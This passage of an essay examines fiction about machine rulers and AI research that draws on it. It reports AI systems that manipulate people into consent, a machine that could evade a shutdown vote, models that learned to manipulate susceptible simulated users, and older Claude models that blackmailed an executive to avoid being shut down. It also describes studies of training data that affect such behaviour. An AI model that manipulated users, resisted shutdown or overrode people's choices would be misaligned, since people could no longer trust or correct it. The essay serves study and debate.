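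She tracks down Lawrence, and together they get the machine to accept that its rescue of humanity was itself a harm. It cannot reconcile this with its laws and breaks down, leaving the two of them in a wilderness without tools. Like Bakst, they have decided for everybody without asking, including the many people the machine had saved who were not bored.

Unlike the humanoids, Wright's machines, the Sophotechs, will not use force or fraud, and they will not protect people from themselves. A Sophotech would sell a rope to a mountain climber, whom the humanoids would stop, and tell him the odds. People in *The Golden Age* can go bankrupt or retire forever into a private dream, and the machines, though far wiser, will not intervene. One Sophotech explains that if machines overruled people for their own good, people's lives would in effect belong to the machines.

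The hero, Phaethon, is living comfortably when he finds that some of his memories are missing. He had agreed to give them up after his plan to settle other stars alarmed his neighbours. He can have them back, but a private body called the College of Hortators will then urge everyone to shun him, and exile will end his access to immortality. Nobody has forced him, at least as the Sophotechs define force. His contentment depends on an agreement he can't remember, so he has no reason to reconsider it until he discovers the gap.

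Phaethon is better off than Huxley's Betas because the memories still exist and belong to him, and he opens the box. But the rule against force doesn't prohibit a boycott that nearly everyone joins, and machines that are fond of him let it happen.

In *WALL-E*, unlike in the other works, the order the machine follows was sensible when a human gave it. A corporation has covered Earth in rubbish and sent people on a five-year cruise while robots clean up. The clean-up fails, and the head of the corporation secretly orders the ships' autopilots not to return. Seven hundred years later, the passengers of the *Axiom* lie in hovering chairs with screens in front of their faces and can barely stand. When a probe brings back a living plant, proof that Earth can support life again, the autopilot tries to get rid of the plant. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has since used the film as a warning.

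The executive told the autopilots to stay away without telling them why. If he had told them to stay away until something grew, the plant would have ended the voyage. Under the order he gave, the plant only makes disobedience more likely. Passenger complaints couldn't have exposed the mistake, because the passengers are comfortable and nobody has told them about the order.

In *WALL-E*, the captain can compare his own life with how people used to live because the ship's computer still has recordings of Earth. Vashti, in "The Machine Stops", had only a manual. The captain asks about soil, stays up watching people farm and dance, then struggles to his feet and turns off the autopilot. The film is generous to the passengers, who walk out onto a ruined planet in good spirits. Some people in their place, including some of those who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, would probably have wanted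 the autopilot back.

### Nine people in ten

"Failed Utopia #4-2" begins with Stephen Grass waking in a stone cell beside a beautiful woman whom a machine created five minutes earlier. The machine appears as a withered old figure and tells him a fable about a fool who raised a genie from infancy. The fool wished for people to be happy, because he thought this included every other wish. He added 107 precautions, including that the genie must not want to lie or tamper with anyone's mind.

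The machine has reversed Stephen's ageing and made killing impossible. It has also moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, because it has worked out that men and women cannot make each other as happy as partners designed for the purpose. Stephen, who has a wife, Helen, and a daughter, objects. The machine tells him that it understands perfectly and knows how people would have wanted their programmer to write its goal, "but I was not programmed to care". Its list of prohibitions does not include acting against Stephen's refusal.

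One precaution does take account of what people think, by requiring the machine to end itself once 90% of humanity has asked for its death. The machine mentions that the figure is now about 89.8%. A moment later it disappears, and Stephen walks out onto the grass of Mars.

Sledge would have welcomed a rule like this, because using it doesn't require reaching the machine's brain or proving that its values are wrong. A thief with a few followers could not trigger it. It also leaves the decision to the people who have to live with the result. Among the other rulers in these stories, only the Culture's Minds do that.

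But the rule removes the machine without reversing what it did. The families stay apart, and the only thing that could have reunited them is gone. Removing the machine is better than letting it continue, but does little to help the families.

The rule also depends on people's anger lasting until enough of them have expressed it. The machine expects people to be much happier starting about a week after the change. Suppose that 95% of them want it gone on the first day, that half of the remaining opponents change their minds each week, and that the machine counts only people who currently want it gone. After *t* weeks the share is 95 × 0.5ᵗ percent, so any threshold can be met only for a limited time.

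| Share of people needed to end the machine | Time until contentment puts it out of reach |
|---|---|
| 90% | 13 hours |
| 70% | 3 days |
| 50% | 6½ days |
| 25% | 13½ days |

Even a threshold of 1% would become unreachable in under seven weeks. It would also have let about 70 million people, at the population of 2009, shut down a machine that everybody else was right to want. No threshold solves both problems, because the figure does not distinguish people who stopped objecting because they were wrong from people who merely got used to things.

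The story's wording suggests a running total of everyone who has ever asked. This would be sturdier, because a request would still count after the person who made it cheered up, though people who cheered up before asking would still not be counted. But because the total never falls, a population that does not age could eventually lose even an excellent ruler. If 1% of those who had never asked did so each year, perhaps on a bad day, the total would pass 90% after about 230 years.

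Babies cannot ask for anything, and children under five were roughly 9% of the world's population in 2009. If the machine counted them in the total, nearly everyone else would have to agree.

A machine that wanted to survive could get around the rule without lying to anyone by moving a fifth of humanity each month. On the same assumptions, the share of angry people would never go much above 20% unless those still waiting became frightened, and by then they would be receiving cheerful reports from Mars. Yudkowsky's machine does everything at once and is gone within minutes of explaining itself to Stephen.

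Whether a machine would try this depends on whether it wants to be shut down. A machine that wants to keep running will try to stay under 90%, while one that wants to be shut down will try to be hated. Some readers suspect that this machine wanted to be shut down, since few choices would have enraged people faster. The rule measures people's opinion of the machine only if the machine is indifferent to being shut down. The withered figure does seem indifferent, but a designer would have to get that indifference right along with everything else.

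People's contentment also keeps the machine's arrangement in place after the machine is gone. The machine has left the men without industry or fast travel, and it tells Stephen that Helen will not stay faithful for the decades he will need to reach her. By the time anyone can build a spacecraft, most of the people who might have used it will have been happy with someone else for years.

Many of Yudkowsky's first readers liked this world. They pointed out that nobody in it would grow old or die by violence, and some said they would choose it over their present lives. He was a little shocked, and wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. But he also said he would probably press a button that swapped the real world for this one, because people were dying every day and the swap would allow more time to build a better AI. Other readers thought the world's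 defenders had forgotten their sisters, friends and colleagues. A few said the same of Yudkowsky, since the story mentions hardly any ties between men and women except romance and parenthood.

### Consent by persuasion

Iceman announced *Friendship Is Optimal* as a story about an optimizer programmed to "satisfy human values through friendship and ponies". The story borrows its setting from the children's television series *My Little Pony*. According to the plot summary on the fan wiki TV Tropes, a programmer named Hanna builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online game for the toy company Hasbro. CelestAI appears as the series' ruling princess. It invents a way to move a human mind permanently into the game, which turns the person into a pony and destroys their body.

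CelestAI may not do this without consent, and it may not coerce anyone. It needs a person's spoken or written consent before it alters their mind. Hanna wrote these limits carefully enough that CelestAI has to work around them through persuasion.

Lars, a money-minded colleague of Hanna's, doesn't want to be a pony. CelestAI gets him drunk at one of its centres, and he says yes. He thinks he has had one beer, but CelestAI has apparently put far more alcohol than that into his blood. Under the rule, saying the right words is enough, even if the speaker is drunk or doesn't understand them. When Lars protests that arranging someone's circumstances until he gives in amounts to force, CelestAI answers that it is not coercion as Hanna defined it.

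He then has a miserable month as a pony. He learns that CelestAI could have altered his brain so that he would enjoy being one, and that he would have refused if it had offered earlier. He asks why it didn't arrange for him to want the alteration. CelestAI just looks at him, and he realizes that it used the month to do this. He asks for the alteration and gets it.

For that one month Lars was the kind of judge Mill wanted, because he had lived both ways. His judgment was unfavourable, and CelestAI used it to get him to request a change that removed it.

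CelestAI can also persuade people without tricks, because it can ask again after every refusal and an acceptance is final. If a reluctant person has a 2% chance of giving in each time and CelestAI asks once a week, the chance that they have agreed is 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%, after one year and more than 99% after five. If CelestAI needed a yes three weeks in a row, the five-year chance would drop to about 0.2%, although a second yes would presumably come more easily than the first. Such a waiting period would therefore protect Lars better than a stricter ban on force.

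Refusing also gets harder as people who do necessary but unrewarding jobs emigrate to the game, because life outside becomes more difficult for those who remain. CelestAI doesn't have to threaten them. One man holds out until he dies, the last human on Earth, and CelestAI then turns the planet into computing machinery.

Yudkowsky's 90% rule would never have stopped CelestAI, because most of humanity is never angry with it at any one time. CelestAI takes people one by one, when each is ready to agree, and they are happy soon afterwards.

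### Utopia or horror

Readers disagree about whether *Friendship Is Optimal* ends well. A post called *my favorite depiction of utopia* lists it and "Failed Utopia #4-2" among depictions of utopian or nearly utopian worlds. But according to another TV Tropes page, some people needed to be told that the story was cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment.

Readers who like the outcome tend to compare it with the alternatives. Other programmers in the story are building their own AIs, and CelestAI destroys one that is about to release a plague that would freeze every human face in something like a smile. The people CelestAI uploads don't age or fall ill, and each lives in a world designed around what they value. These readers think Hanna made only a small error, adding a few unnecessary words about friendship and ponies to instructions that were otherwise about right.

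Horrified readers think the error is in the limits she wrote. Some blame the consent rule, which let CelestAI manipulate nearly anyone into saying yes. Others object to what happens outside the game, where CelestAI spreads from galaxy to galaxy and takes apart everything that doesn't fit its programmed definition of a human, including inhabited planets. One alien species fits the definition and becomes ponies, and CelestAI kills the rest to supply its computer with material. This killing would be an atrocity however good the ponies' lives were, so a reader can accept everything the first group says about contentment and still call the ending a catastrophe.

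The two groups are less opposed than they sound. *Friendship is Optimal*, a post on a forum for another science fiction series, the Eldraeverse, expresses both views. It calls most of humanity "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky" compared with everyone else who might tinker with such machines, but still favors rather tighter rules on consent. Yudkowsky judged his own story the same way, calling it a failure but saying he would press the button. People have good reason to accept a result that is better than the alternatives, but this doesn't show that the instruction was right.

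Readers can disagree about whether the ponies themselves have good lives. Those who think a life is good if it satisfies the person living it have no objection to Lars's life once CelestAI has altered him, but those who think it matters how he came to be satisfied will point to the beer and the miserable month. Learning more about his mood couldn't settle this, because both sides already accept that he is happy.

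*My favorite depiction of utopia*, a later story about whether stricter consent would help, adapts the epilogue of Alexander Wales's web serial *Worth the Candle*. In the story, an all-powerful intelligence remakes the world and sends each person a representative to explain the change. The representatives cannot lie, and they don't read minds without permission. They ask before healing a bad knee and again before changing anything else. When a mother wants her dead son back, they say they must first consult the other people his return would affect, which will take about three hours.

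With them, Lars would at least have been safe from the beer. But when one representative enters a university classroom, the students vanish, each to a private conversation. The teacher, Mercen, objects that nobody asked them. She answers that people need information before they can consent to anything. He tells her that power is coercive even when nobody uses it, because the threat is still present in the conversation. She agrees that the imbalance will always exist, and says her side thought it better to be open about it.

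## How writers on AI have used the stories, 2014 to 2026

While novelists were inventing machines with one badly worded goal, philosophers and computer scientists were beginning to treat such machines as an engineering problem. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a machine told to make people happy might simply put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. He called the machine ruler a "sovereign", a system with an open-ended mandate to act in the world to pursue long-range goals. The writers who followed him mostly assumed that a badly instructed sovereign would be a disaster, and used the stories to ask about one that worked as intended.

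### Tegmark's list of futures

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, described twelve possible futures with advanced AI in *Life 3.0* (2017) and asked readers which they would prefer. In one, which he calls the benevolent dictator, everybody knows that an AI runs the world, and most people approve. It has divided the earth into sectors for different tastes, including art, religion and pleasure, and people can move between them. Visitors to the knowledge sector can ask the AI to hold back certain beautiful insights and lead them close enough to discover them on their own. The AI also watches everyone and enforces its rules strictly.

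Tegmark's protector god is just as powerful, but it hides so well that many people doubt it exists. It steps in only where people will still feel in control of their own lives, and it has to allow some preventable suffering to stay hidden.

A person who dislikes the benevolent dictator at least knows whom to blame. Under the protector god, parents whose child dies of a disease that the AI could have cured have no reason to suspect that a decision was made, so they can't object to the policy behind it. If the AI has struck the wrong balance between secrecy and mercy, the people harmed by the mistake are the least able to point it out.

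Tegmark found no agreement about which future was best, and thought they all contained something objectionable. Readers' choices may also reflect a preference for the life they already know, a problem De Brigard found with the experience machine. Someone who grew up in the art sector might reject life in 2017 just as quickly.

### Russell and the shoelaces

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would have a reason to ask questions, watch what people do and let them switch it off. Sledge's humanoids had no doubts about their directive, so they could not treat anything he said as evidence that they were wrong. Near the end of the book, Russell asks what could still go wrong if his proposal succeeded, and turns to "The Machine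 Stops" and *WALL-E*.

Russell argues that civilization has always depended on knowledge in human heads, which each generation has had to learn from the one before. He estimates that this has taken about a trillion person-years so far. In his view, once machines can hold the knowledge and act on it, people lose the practical reason to learn it. A generation that didn't learn it would find it very hard to start again, because only the machines would be left to teach them. The studies of doctors and programmers described earlier cover too short a time to support or refute a claim about whole generations.

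Russell compares the right kind of machine to a parent who could easily tie a child's shoelaces but chooses not to. He doubts that people will remain children for ever, partly because children cannot switch their parents off. But he thinks machines could not solve the problem alone. People would need a cultural movement towards ability and independence, which he compares to Sparta's military ethos. He admits that this would mean engineering people's preferences on a global scale, possibly with the machines' help.

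Russell's argument ends uncomfortably close to Mond, who also engineered preferences on a global scale. Russell wants people to be better able to run their own affairs and to disagree, which is nearly the opposite of what Mond wanted. But a machine that decides how much effort is good for someone is making the sort of decision Russell hoped to leave to people. People also become less able to switch the machine off as they grow feebler, contrary to the ending of *WALL-E*.

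### Better guides than people

Russell's machines learn what is good from human preferences. The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold point out that people do terrible things to one another and to other creatures, so a powerful machine that was no better than people would be dangerous. For safety's sake they want machines that are ethically superhuman, but they see two problems. People are confused and divided about their own ideals, which makes it hard to tell a machine what to look for. And if a machine did become ethically superhuman, people who let it guide them might have to give up some of their autonomy.

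A benevolent machine ruler might, for example, stop people from favouring their own tribe. Price and Vold acknowledge that losing the freedom to behave badly is often progress, as it was when countries ended slavery and child labour in factories. But they worry that the machines might be so good at curtailing people's options "that we don't notice the fences", and they ask whether anyone wants "a life in a well-curated moral zoo".

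They think a small version of the problem already exists. An AI could allocate a health system's resources more fairly and cheaply than people do, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. Some of that discretion is only privilege, but it also lets a doctor notice when a sensible rule has produced a cruel result for her patient, and do something about it. Removing it would make the health system fairer on average, but fewer of the cases its rules handle badly would come to light.

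An earlier essay, The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*, denies that anyone could build such a guide. It imagines a child asking a robot babysitter for ice cream. To be certain of doing the right thing, the robot would first have to settle open questions in medicine, child psychology and parenting. In harder cases, the essay argues, good things conflict and no amount of computing shows which matters more. This is a strong objection to anyone who promises a machine that can't go wrong. But human babysitters make such decisions every day without settling those questions, and parents rehire the ones who decide sensibly.

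The same New Atlantis essay responds to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suggested in 2011 that humanity might need an "AI Nanny". The essay argues that such a nanny might grant people liberty but could never understand their longing for it without having longings of its own. It is not clear that the nanny would need to understand this longing to grant liberty, since a humanoid could have left Underhill's workshop unlocked without knowing what it is like to want to be in there.

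### Purpose in a solved world

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Deep Utopia* (2024), this time assuming that the machines are safe, societies are well governed, and technology can do nearly everything that physics allows. He asks what would be left for people to do.

He distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In the shallow kind, machines do all the paid work, and people still have sport, friends, hobbies and children. In the deep kind, these pursuits disappear too, or at least no longer require effort. A pill has the effects of exercise, a program that knows people's tastes shops better than they can, and a robot might be better at bringing up their children.

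One of Bostrom's answers is artificial purpose, in which people set themselves a goal that they can meet only by their own effort, like a climber who ignores the cable car. Another is purpose that comes from other people, as when a friend wants you in particular to sing at her wedding and no machine can take your place. Underhill could go on mending his screen door on these terms if he were allowed a hammer.

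People in the world Bostrom imagines could also adjust their own minds so that they never felt bored. He therefore asks whether a life could be objectively boring even if the person living it never feels bored. This question brings him close to the older stories, because contentment is no longer enough to show that a life is good, and he argues at length about what living well means. But he assumes good government from the first page, so the people in his book never have to find out whether they have it.

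### The Culture as a goal

Banks is the favourite author of such stories among the heads of technology companies. Boucher and McAvan's *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* collects their tributes. Elon Musk described himself in 2018 as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", and his family office is named Excession, after the novel in which Minds secretly provoke a war. Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for a public reading list in 2015. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called the Culture books the best picture of a future after AI reaches human level.

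Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the most definite use of the stories. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what powerful AI could do for health, poverty and peace, and ends with *The Player of Games*. In the novel, Gurgeh beats the emperor of Azad at a game the empire designed around ruthless competition. Amodei takes this to illustrate that the Culture's values are a winning strategy, because fairness and cooperation tend to draw people together.

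The match in Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games* works as an illustration, but it can't support Amodei's claim that the Culture's values are a winning strategy, because Banks decided who won. Amodei also leaves out the blackmail that got Gurgeh to play, and a reader could cite the same match to argue that the Culture wins by manipulating people.

Elsewhere in the essay Amodei comes closer to describing a machine ruler. For a world where AI does nearly all the work, he suggests, among other things, an economy in which AI systems give people resources for whatever the systems judge worth rewarding, with those judgments ultimately based on human values. He says all his suggestions have many possible problems and would need a lot of experimentation. This one raises the difficulties in Banks, because people who objected to what the systems rewarded would still depend on them for an income.

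Banks was a socialist who disliked the very rich, but his novels also show superintelligent machines running a society on everyone's behalf, while Special Circumstances does bad things for good ends. Boucher and McAvan, who teach literature, think this appeals to the admirers because it gives people who are disrupting the present a flattering way to describe themselves and makes government by machines look like an absence of politics. They call the novels ideological "readymades", stories available to anyone who needs to justify a plan, but do not claim that the novels cause anyone's decisions.

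Their evidence supports that modest version. A company's choice of names shows what its founder enjoys reading but very little about what he will do. They also quote the novelist Charles Stross, who complains that billionaires have mistaken cautionary tales for a road map. That complaint would be fair against someone who admired the World State, but admirers of the Culture are right that Banks meant it to be a good place.

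Banks's Culture novels offer almost no guidance on how to reach a society like the Culture, because he never wrote one about the rebellion that founded it. Nobody owns the Minds, whereas the people praising the Culture run companies that own their AI systems and sell access to them. Those people are responsible for part of the transition that the novels leave out.

### Whose preferences count

Price and Vold's unnoticed fences and Bostrom's adjustable minds raise the same problem, that a machine might change the people whose approval it needs. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which Russell co-wrote, states this problem mathematically. The usual model of a decision-making machine has a list of situations, a list of actions, a rule for how each action changes the situation, and one score for each outcome. The machine chooses the plan with the highest total score.

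Carroll and colleagues add a list of states of mind the person might be in. Each state has its own scores, and the machine's actions can move the person from one state to another. The designer then has to decide which scores to add up, and in some cases no plan is best by every state's scores.

In their example, an AI can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Bob's current self would score each showing at −100, but the showings turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would score each one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the totals for showing him conspiracy theories at every step are as follows.

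| Whose scores count | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −200 | −300 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 | 0 | +100 | +800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +200 | +300 | +1,000 |

If the AI goes by his initial preferences, it should never convert him. If it goes by his current preferences, it should convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, because one bad step makes any number of good ones possible. If it goes by his final preferences, it should convert him even if there is only one step.

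The rules of final and initial preferences correspond quite well to rulers in the stories. Colossus judges itself by final preferences when it tells Forbin that people will come to love it. Sledge applied the rule of initial preferences when he fixed the humanoids' orders according to what he wanted just after a war.

The first row has faults too, though it looks safest. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and will draw him back if he stops believing. It also doesn't reliably leave people alone. In another example, which the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An AI serving his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

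Under the second rule, planning only one step ahead would stop the AI from investing in Bob's conversion. But such planning encourages clickbait, which gets clicks at once and loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids nearly everything. The most cautious rule allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to the AI's doing nothing, so in Bob's case it can never act.

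Suppose instead that the AI is offering swimming lessons to a man who is afraid of water but will love swimming once he can do it. The table is identical, but most people would now side with the bottom row. So nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the machine has taught the man something or corrupted him, just as nobody could tell from the complaints in the opening section whether people had become deprived or sensible. That judgment has to come from outside the model. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage, without any theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

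They also think that ordinary training resembles the bottom row, since people rate replies after reading them, when the replies may already have persuaded them. Later in 2024 Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested something like this by training language models on feedback from users simulated by other language models. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating the others normally, so the average satisfaction score would still have looked excellent. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of training can reward, but not how often real people would be manipulated.

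### Losing influence without a ruler

The machine in Carroll's model has a designer who chose its goal. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future even if no machine was seeking power and nobody had decided to put one in charge. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
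2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. People without wages have less to spend, and workers whom nobody needs gain nothing by striking.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more efficiently.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for instance when companies spend their profits on changing the law.
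6. People could end up unable to influence what happens to them, and eventually perhaps unable to feed themselves.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for work has stayed near 60% for over a century. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of strangers worked for wages to supply it, and he has the money because someone paid him to work. Even the worst states have depended on people, as East Germany did on its border guards, and many states fell when they could no longer feed their people. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens thought.

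Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that new technology has generally made people better off. They answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others, whereas AI may compete with them at nearly all mental work. A second objection is that people would notice the harm and stop it. They answer that the companies that gain from replacing people will also have money to spend on politics and public opinion, and that a firm or country that holds back may lose to one that doesn't.

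In their milder scenario, people might not even try, because the economy grows quickly and they live well on investments or payments from the state. They grow richer every year while deciding less. Nobody has drugged them or falsified anything, and the figures that newspapers report are all improving. This is the closest scenario in the recent literature to Forster's story. It even includes the loss of skill, since Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and students to stop investing in abilities that they think AI will soon replace.

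One weak point is the idea that an institution looks after people only while it needs them. Pensioners do little paid work but get a great deal from democratic governments, because they vote and because younger people expect to be old. This suggests people can keep their rights long after they stop being useful. The example is less reassuring for a society in which nearly everybody is in the pensioners' position and the young have never done much paid work.

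*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that accounts like theirs assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption does need defending. People who were losing their jobs would still have their votes for some years, and might use them to slow AI down. The accounts would still hold if these voters tried and failed, but they do more to explain why that might happen than to show how likely it is.

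### Stories in the training data

Fiction may also affect AI more directly, because language models learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, including novels about machines. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that one possible danger is that models might pick up expectations about their own behaviour from the many stories in which AIs rebel.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Older Claude models often threatened to expose him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that safety training had not covered situations like this, so the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text and treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. They think the models most likely learned how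 an AI in such a story behaves from science fiction. In a related test, a model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

To change those expectations, they had a model write new stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of them about blackmail. Training on these stories and on documents about Claude's constitution cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the character kept calm or set a limit. The researchers are not sure which features of the stories made them work.

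The Next Web reported the finding under the headline *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), a stronger claim than the research supports. Kutasov and colleagues showed that good stories help, but they didn't train a model without the bad ones to see whether it would still blackmail anybody. The work is also a company's study of its own products. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, includes a checklist for researchers, and one item is to write down other explanations for a model's behaviour, such as role-play or confusion. Here the researchers themselves explain the behaviour as role-play, which is not very comforting, because an AI with a real email account would send the threat whether or not it was role-playing.

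Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to the missing experiment. They trained small models from scratch on different collections of text, then had them choose between two options in thousands of scenarios. One option was bad, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. For one model they removed text that mentioned AI, including research papers and fiction about characters like HAL 9000. For two others they added documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The last column shows the results for the first set of questions after the models were trained further as assistants and instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest.

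| Training text | Questions matched to the added documents | Other questions | First set, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Added documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Added documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples made far more difference than bad ones. Oddly, the model in the third row, which had read the most about bad AIs, behaved better than the ordinary one after further training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. When they added the bad documents only at the end of the first stage of training, the model stayed worse.

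Most of the added documents were not stories. The same team also tried fiction, rewriting more than 5,000 out-of-copyright books and tales to include a kind AI, such as a steadfast artificial companion for Huckleberry Finn, and writing nearly 29,000 new stories about a virtuous being. Neither set had nearly as much effect as the plainer documents. Stories are mostly scenery and plot, and Huckleberry Finn's companion has little to do with a question about shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues may have done better because they used larger models and stories that spelled out the character's reasons, but nobody has compared the two methods directly.

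Stories about human characters can also change how a model behaves. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking other people for advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser was helpful until insulted, then gave subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude, up from 0.3% before, and in none where the user stayed polite.

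The researchers then mixed two kinds of character. When told not to do something, the helpful characters started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The trained assistant mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. A model adopts habits more readily from characters who resemble it, and the researchers warn that a character's bad behaviour may therefore have more influence when the character is otherwise like an assistant.

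If that holds generally, the Terminator has little influence on an AI assistant because it is so unlike one. Williamson's humanoid, which speaks sweetly, cooks dinner and wants only to help, is much more similar. None of the experiments described here tested whether models learn to be overprotective from such characters. *With Folded Hands* is also only one story among trillions of words, and Williamson presents the humanoids' service as horrifying, whereas the experiments used thousands of stories that made no such judgment.

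Direct training may outweigh these effects. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used invented documents instead of fiction. They had a model read a very large number of texts about ship dispatchers who follow a fair-minded Charter, then trained it on 8,192 examples of choosing a ship. The fair choice was always the most profitable one too, so either motive could explain the examples. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time.

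The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed so that the dispatcher took the profit. The model now followed the Charter 13% of the time. In conversation it still described and endorsed the Charter about as readily as before.
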